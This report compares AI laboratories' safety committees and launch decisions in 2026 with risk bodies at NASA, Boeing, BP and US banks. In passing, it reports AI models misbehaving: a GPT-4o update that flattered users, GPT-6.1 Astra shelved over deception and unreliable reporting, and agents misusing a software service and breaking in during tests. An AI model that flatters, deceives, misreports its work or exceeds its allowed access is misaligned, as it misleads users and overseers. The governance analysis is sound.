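The evidence from Meta is weaker still. In September 2026, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so it served as an example of a company restraining itself without outside pressure. The claim may be true, but it is a chief executive's description of his own company's caution. It would be more convincing if Meta published the original launch date, the problem its staff found and what they did about it.

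### Two launches that went ahead

In two older cases, people responsible for checking a model had doubts or had not finished their work, and the company went ahead.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI explained in a post on May 2 that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its automated tests looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It gave the test and trial results more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the update, then began withdrawing it three days later.

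The testers' hunch was correct, but they had no power to veto the launch. Strictly applying the Preparedness Framework would not have stopped it either, because the framework did not cover their objection.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when test scores were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new versions early. Seventeen months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable model, over deception and unreliable reporting, which fits this change well. No source connects the two decisions, but it is plausible that OpenAI had learned from the earlier mistake.

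The other case concerns a body with formal authority, Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's technology. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without waiting for the board's approval, The New York Times reported in June 2024.

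Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that some had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed those tests beforehand. Kokotajlo also said the board did nothing to stop the wider launch once it found out, though Microsoft said the early 2023 launch had gone through a safety review.

A veto has no effect if the product team doesn't ask for permission or believes that a small test doesn't count as a release. After the public launch, Microsoft limited the length of Bing conversations because long ones were producing strange replies, but it does not appear to have announced any change to the board's powers.

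### Comparing the cases

In the table, "not named" means the statements and reports discussed above do not identify a body or person, although the company may have identified one elsewhere.

| Case | Who raised the concern | Which body advised | Who decided | What else could explain the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | OpenAI's safety team | Not named | OpenAI; person not named | Poor product quality; public scrutiny; a cheaper model ready to launch |
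| GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals strengthened, November 2026 | SecureBio | SecureBio, as an outside tester | OpenAI; person not named | OpenAI's staff may have found the same fault |
| GPT-6 Astra restricted, September 2026 | OpenAI's internal evaluators | Not named | OpenAI; person not named | Plans to sell cyber tools to approved customers |
| OpenAI's August 2026 pause | Hugging Face incident and evidence about Astra | Safety and Security Committee received briefings; its advice is unknown | OpenAI; person not named | Urgent need to secure the research systems |
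| OpenAI's September 2026 pause | Automated monitors and the staff who reviewed the alert | Not named | OpenAI; person not named | Urgent need to fix the network |
| Anthropic's paused environments, summer 2026 | Not named | Not named | Anthropic; person not named | Break-ins during its tests |
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Not named | Not named | Anthropic; person not named | Unknown; Anthropic ruled out safety incidents |
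| Meta's Muse delay, 2026 | Not named | Not named | Meta; person not named | Unknown |
| GPT-4o update released, April 2025 | Expert testers | Not named | OpenAI; person not named | Good test scores and positive user feedback |
| GPT-4 tested in India, late 2022 | Kokotajlo, afterwards | Deployment Safety Board had not reviewed the tests | Microsoft | Microsoft may not have considered a small test a release |

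The record is weakest in the middle columns, because companies describe a danger and then say what "we" decided, without saying what part the committee played. The cases support the claim that safety evidence can change a release. They do not show whether executives with the same test results would have decided differently without the Safety Advisory Group.

### What system cards leave out

OpenAI has sometimes included a committee's advice in its system cards. In its April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, the company wrote that the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached the High threshold in any tracked category.

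This documents the group's work, but it is a classification rather than advice about whether to launch. It also helped OpenAI proceed with a release it wanted, so it doesn't show whether the group would have prevailed in a disagreement.

The passage thezvi quotes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is less specific. OpenAI wrote "we determined" when reporting that both new models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and added that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released at the High level for AI self-improvement. Readers cannot tell from the passage whether the advisory group agreed, asked for conditions or recommended waiting.

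OpenAI has also introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that Astra and similar models had to pass before staff could use them. This could have more influence than advice, because a failed test should stop a model without anyone having to persuade an executive. Outsiders could judge how strict the process is if they knew how many versions had failed and whether OpenAI had ever made an exception.

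The missing records create a bias that can go in either direction. Suppose the advisory group objects to ten launches and executives follow its advice on two. If OpenAI announces only those two, executives appear to follow the group's advice every time. Companies have more reason to publicise a delay that makes them look careful than an objection they overruled.

But private influence can also go unrecorded. A research manager who expects the group to reject a model may fix it beforehand or never propose a launch, as in the toy example, and neither decision would be announced. An approval without visible objections could therefore mean that the group is weak or that everyone takes it seriously.

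Between September 3 and November 17, 2026, OpenAI released at least eight models in its GPT-6 series to some or all of its customers, and it is known to have shelved one. It has not published how many of these launches the Safety Advisory Group reviewed, how often the group recommended a delay or stronger safeguards, or how often executives rejected those recommendations. It could do so without revealing anything useful to an attacker or a competitor.

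## What have risk bodies created after accidents achieved in other industries?

AI laboratories' risk bodies are too young to judge their long-term effect, but similar bodies in other industries have longer records. NASA created an independent engineering centre after a shuttle disaster and was still funding it in 2021. Boeing's reforms after two crashes had only partly reached its workforce five years later. BP gave a new safety unit strong powers, but the evidence is more about the unit's design than its results. Banks with stronger risk managers did better in the 2008 financial crisis, but a later law forcing banks to appoint risk officers had no clear benefit.

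### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Some 16 days earlier, about 82 seconds after liftoff, a chunk of foam had breached the left wing, according to Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam that struck the shuttle. It also found that NASA had already tried to fix the problem once. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a commission asked for a safety office that had direct authority and enough staff and was independent of the programmes it oversaw. NASA created the office that July, but its head had no direct authority, and safety staff around the agency still depended on other programmes for money. Government auditors pointed this out in 1990, but NASA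 had still not centralised the funding when Columbia was lost.

NASA told the Columbia investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the investigators concluded that the agency did not work this way in practice. During the flight, the engineers who assessed the foam strike had the right expertise, but their instructions were vague and they had little direct contact with the managers running the mission.

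The investigators wanted an independent technical authority to set the shuttle's engineering standards. According to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Recommendations*, only this authority would grant exceptions to them. It would also verify that a shuttle was ready to launch and decide which events counted as anomalies. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

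NASA had grown used to foam strikes, which shows why the power to define an anomaly matters. If a programme can call a fault normal, its safety reviewers may never get to examine it. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar judgement on June 27, when they saw agents misusing a software service and advised that the tests could continue.

NASA also set up the Engineering and Safety Center in 2003. The centre gives independent opinions on technical problems that employees or programmes bring to it. SpaceNews reported at the time that it could draw on about 250 people across NASA, and that the agency's administrator said it would have "direct operational influence on any agency mission". The programmes it reviews do not fund it. But NASA says programme managers remain responsible for safety, so the centre mainly advises.

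Disputes between a programme and the centre can go to NASA's chief engineer and then to the administrator. NASA's history of the centre describes times when the two disagreed about whether a programme was ready to launch. NASA calls these cases uncommon and takes them as a sign that the arrangement was working. They are at least evidence that the centre did not simply approve what programmes wanted, although NASA is describing its own success.

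The shuttle's return to flight was less reassuring. A task group judged that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next launch, according to a secondary account by BTW Media. Discovery flew anyway in July 2005. Its fuel tank shed another large piece of foam, so NASA paused flights again and redesigned the tank.

The shuttle made 22 flights after Columbia without another fatal accident, but this is weak evidence that it had become safer. The first 113 flights, including Columbia's last, had two fatal accidents, according to Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large*. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 67%.

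The evidence that the centre lasted is better. Warwick, a FlightGlobal reporter, quotes the investigators as having no confidence in relying for long on "renewed post-accident vigilance". NASA's *Safety, Security, and Mission Services*, part of its 2021 budget, lists the centre under an agency-wide funding line for technical authority. Separate funding probably helped the centre last, because a programme short of money could not save any by cutting its reviewers.

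### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's directors first formed a temporary committee to review how the company designed and developed aircraft. The committee met from April to August 2019 and then submitted its recommendations, so it counts as a taskforce in this report.

Boeing's directors then created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee the safety of the company's products from design to operation. They also set up a product safety organisation that reported to both the chief engineer and the committee, which gave the directors a source of information besides the chief executive. The committee also advises on how safety should affect executives' pay, but its stated remit does not mention a power to halt production.

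In 2020, Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety management. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, selected a panel that conducted more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. The panel's conclusions appeared in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests or do other certification work on the FAA's behalf. The panel found that Boeing had made some progress by separating the management of this work from its design engineers and business units, which left managers fewer opportunities to interfere. But managers could still punish an uncooperative employee through salary decisions or by ranking them higher for temporary layoffs. Some engineers also had little contact with their new supervisors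 and still answered to the old ones.

Warnings were not reliably passed on either. Boeing opened a confidential reporting system called Speak Up in 2019, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not verify that managers systematically recorded and resolved those concerns. A manager might also investigate a complaint from within their own chain of command.

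Product safety accounted for only about 4% of Boeing executives' bonuses in 2022 (5 percentage points of an award worth 116% of the target). The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether the reforms to the certification work were effective, but Boeing did not supply any. Employees in all kinds of jobs doubted that the wider safety programme would last.

The panel reviewed Boeing's commercial aircraft business generally, so its findings are only indirect evidence about the directors' committee. They do not show how often the committee challenged an executive or what happened when it did. But they suggest that even a well-designed committee would have missed some of what workers knew. OpenAI's board committee has a similar weakness because its part-time members rely on staff to pass on warnings such as those from May and June 2026.

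On January 5, 2024, shortly before the panel finished, a door plug came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024). The panel did not investigate the accident, but it said publicly known quality problems had added to its concerns. That September, the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

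### BP after Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and injured 17. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) lists corporate governance and safety culture among the key issues in the accident.

That September, BP announced a Safety and Operational Risk unit, whose head, Mark Bly, reported directly to the chief executive. According to EHS Today's *BP Creates New Safety and Risk Division*, the unit had authority to intervene in all of BP's technical activities and would audit whether they met common standards.

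The unit placed its own experts inside BP's operating businesses. On a drilling project, for example, its representative could watch the work closely and step in if the team fell below BP's standards, without answering to the manager who wanted the well finished. This resembles the compromise suggested earlier for AI laboratories, in which specialists work among researchers but someone else decides their pay and promotion.

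BP had made a similar promise before, appointing a safety chief after a 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A spokesman said Bly would have a stronger role than earlier safety chiefs because his representatives could intervene, according to Claims Journal's *BP to Restructure, Create New Safety Unit* (2010).

BP's earlier reforms fell short. In October 2009, US workplace safety officials fined the company a record $87 million for failing to correct hazards after the Texas City refinery explosion, a speaker told a U.S. Senate hearing. Inspectors had found hundreds of violations of an agreement to repair the refinery. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded about six months after the fine. The two accidents may not share a cause, since a refinery and an offshore rig have different managers and dangers. But even at Texas City, a new safety chief had not been enough to make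 BP keep its promises.

The 2010 unit is harder to judge. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported that it was fully operational and quoted a June 2011 note in which Bly told staff he was "enthused by what we have accomplished so far". Such statements from the unit's first year are evidence of what BP intended. To show that the power to intervene changed anything, BP would need to report how often the unit's staff used it, what they stopped and whether managers overruled them.

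### What the banks add

Unlike the three accident cases, banks provide a large enough sample for statistics. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the assets in the US banking system at the end of 2007.

The researchers built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was in each year from 1994 to 2009. It combines six measures:

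- whether the bank had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives;
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience;
- whether the committee met more often than average.

Their main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the average bank, this was 4.7%. They then estimated an equation that, in simplified form, was:

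tail risk this year = a + b × last year's index + effects of size, profits, loans and other factors

Banks with stronger risk management tended to have smaller losses on their worst days (lower tail risk) the following year. In the basic comparison, a rise of one standard deviation in the risk management index, a typical difference between banks, went with 5.4% lower tail risk. Comparing each bank with itself over time gave a figure of 13.2%. A bank that would otherwise lose 4.7% on its worst days would lose about 4.4% by the first estimate or 4.1% by the second.

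Banks that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had 10.6% lower tail risk during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. Ellul and Yerramilli warned against relying on the exact sizes of these results, because the comparisons did not control for every lasting difference between banks.

**Cautious banks may simply hire strong risk managers**, in which case the banks' caution, rather than the managers, may prevent the losses. The researchers found some support for this. Banks that suffered the most in Russia's 1998 financial crisis had weaker risk management in later years, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. Banks' attitudes to risk seem to have been fairly fixed, even after a bad shock.

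Comparing each bank with itself removes the effect of a fixed attitude to risk, but not of a change in attitude. A bank might become more cautious, cut its risks and promote its risk officer all at once. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore looked at how much other banks of a similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. This helped predict a bank's later score but was unlikely to reflect a change in that bank's own attitude. Using only the part of the score predicted this way, they still found that higher scores went with lower tail risk.

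The method is reasonable but not conclusive, since banks of similar size may also share customers, markets and pressure from regulators. The researchers thought both explanations mattered in practice and were very hard to separate.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. A later study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), used this change in the law to get closer to an experiment. It compared banks that had to add these roles with banks that already had them, and banks just above the size limits with banks just below.

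The study found that adding a committee had no effect on risk. One of its two methods gave weak evidence that adding a risk officer slightly increased risk. Banks in general became less risky after the law passed, but the new roles did not explain the improvement. The study is a working paper, so it carries less weight than a peer-reviewed one, and its results apply best to banks near the size limits.

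The two studies are compatible because they examined different things. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing a risk officer had and how active and experienced the committee was, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether having the roles made a difference. A bank can satisfy the law by appointing a risk officer whom its traders ignore. Another study, *Risk governance*, found that US banks performed better if their boards had adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept.

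This is a reason not to expect the White House Accord's requirement for a board committee to achieve much on its own at AI laboratories. We would learn more from knowing how often OpenAI's committee meets and whether the head of safety has the same pay and rank as the executives who want to launch.

### Comparing the four cases

| Body | Reporting line | Stop authority | Access to information | Persistence |
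|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's Engineering and Safety Center | Chief engineer, with appeal to the administrator | None of its own; it can take an objection to the top | Its own experts and budget; employees can raise concerns | Still in NASA's 2021 budget |
| Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee | Part of the board | None mentioned in its remit | Direct reports from the product safety organisation; some workers' concerns may not reach it | Permanent committee, but staff doubted in 2023–24 that the wider reforms would last |
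| BP's safety and operational risk unit | Chief executive | Could intervene in all technical activities | Its own staff inside operating businesses | Unknown; reforms after an earlier accident fell short |
| Risk managers at US banks | Varied | Not measured | Not measured | Average strength rose from 1994 to 2009, but not especially at the banks hit hardest in 1998 |

BP's unit had the most formal authority to stop operations, but the evidence that it was effective is the weakest. NASA's centre had less formal power but has a clearer record, perhaps because its independent funding and right of appeal made it hard to ignore.

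In 2002, a task force proposed a stronger arrangement for the shuttle, in which an independent safety body would hold one of three "keys" to a launch and NASA and its main contractor would hold the others. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the idea imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to shut down launch preparations. Under the three-key system, a launch cannot go ahead until the safety body agrees. OpenAI's board committee can stop a release, but the release goes ahead if the committee says nothing, so a release could go ahead because the directors did not hear about a problem in time.

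Boeing's experience suggests that a reporting channel is not much use if employees don't trust it. To get information, BP put safety staff where the work happened, and NASA paid independent experts to investigate for themselves. An AI laboratory could do both fairly cheaply, because much of the evidence is already in its computer logs.

Keeping a risk body effective over time is the hardest part. NASA's 1986 safety office continued to exist but lacked the independence it was supposed to have, so a body's survival doesn't prove that it still works. A laboratory could try to avoid this by giving its risk body a protected budget and letting outsiders check it every few years, long after news coverage of the incident has ended.

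### Where the comparison with AI laboratories fails

The companies in these cases had regulators with power over them. The FAA has to certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, so it could withhold approval from Boeing while the company carried out its reforms. BP faced inspections and fines, and supervisors could examine banks' books. NASA was largely responsible for its own safety but answered to Congress for its budget. No US or EU regulator has to approve an AI model before its launch, so a laboratory's internal body has less outside pressure supporting it. A body that worked moderately well at Boeing might therefore achieve less at OpenAI.

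Regulators did not fully solve the problem, however. The Boeing panel heard of cases in which FAA managers had overruled the FAA's own specialists in agreements with the company.

Risk is also harder to measure for AI agents than for spaceflight or banking. Even the shuttle's short record gave a rough risk of one fatal accident in every 57 flights, and banks have new share prices every trading day, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI agents. The number of known incidents depends heavily on how hard a laboratory looks for them, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's searches of old test runs showed. If a new taskforce finds twice as many incidents as before, the agents may have become more dangerous, or the taskforce may be searching more thoroughly.

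Spaceflight, aviation and oil drilling also had established engineering standards. NASA's investigators could propose an authority with sole power to grant exceptions to requirements because those requirements were already written down. At AI laboratories, the people who judge whether a safeguard is good enough often have to invent the standard as well. OpenAI had no published standard for Critical safeguards when it began to suspect that Astra might need them. Without a rule to cite against the launch, a reviewer in that position has to persuade others what the rule should be.

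AI laboratories do have one advantage, because they can repeat their accidents safely. NASA could not fly Columbia again to see whether a new procedure would have saved it, but OpenAI replayed the July agents' activity to test its new monitors. A risk body with access to such records could check its reforms within days, though it would still need to test them on failures nobody had seen before.
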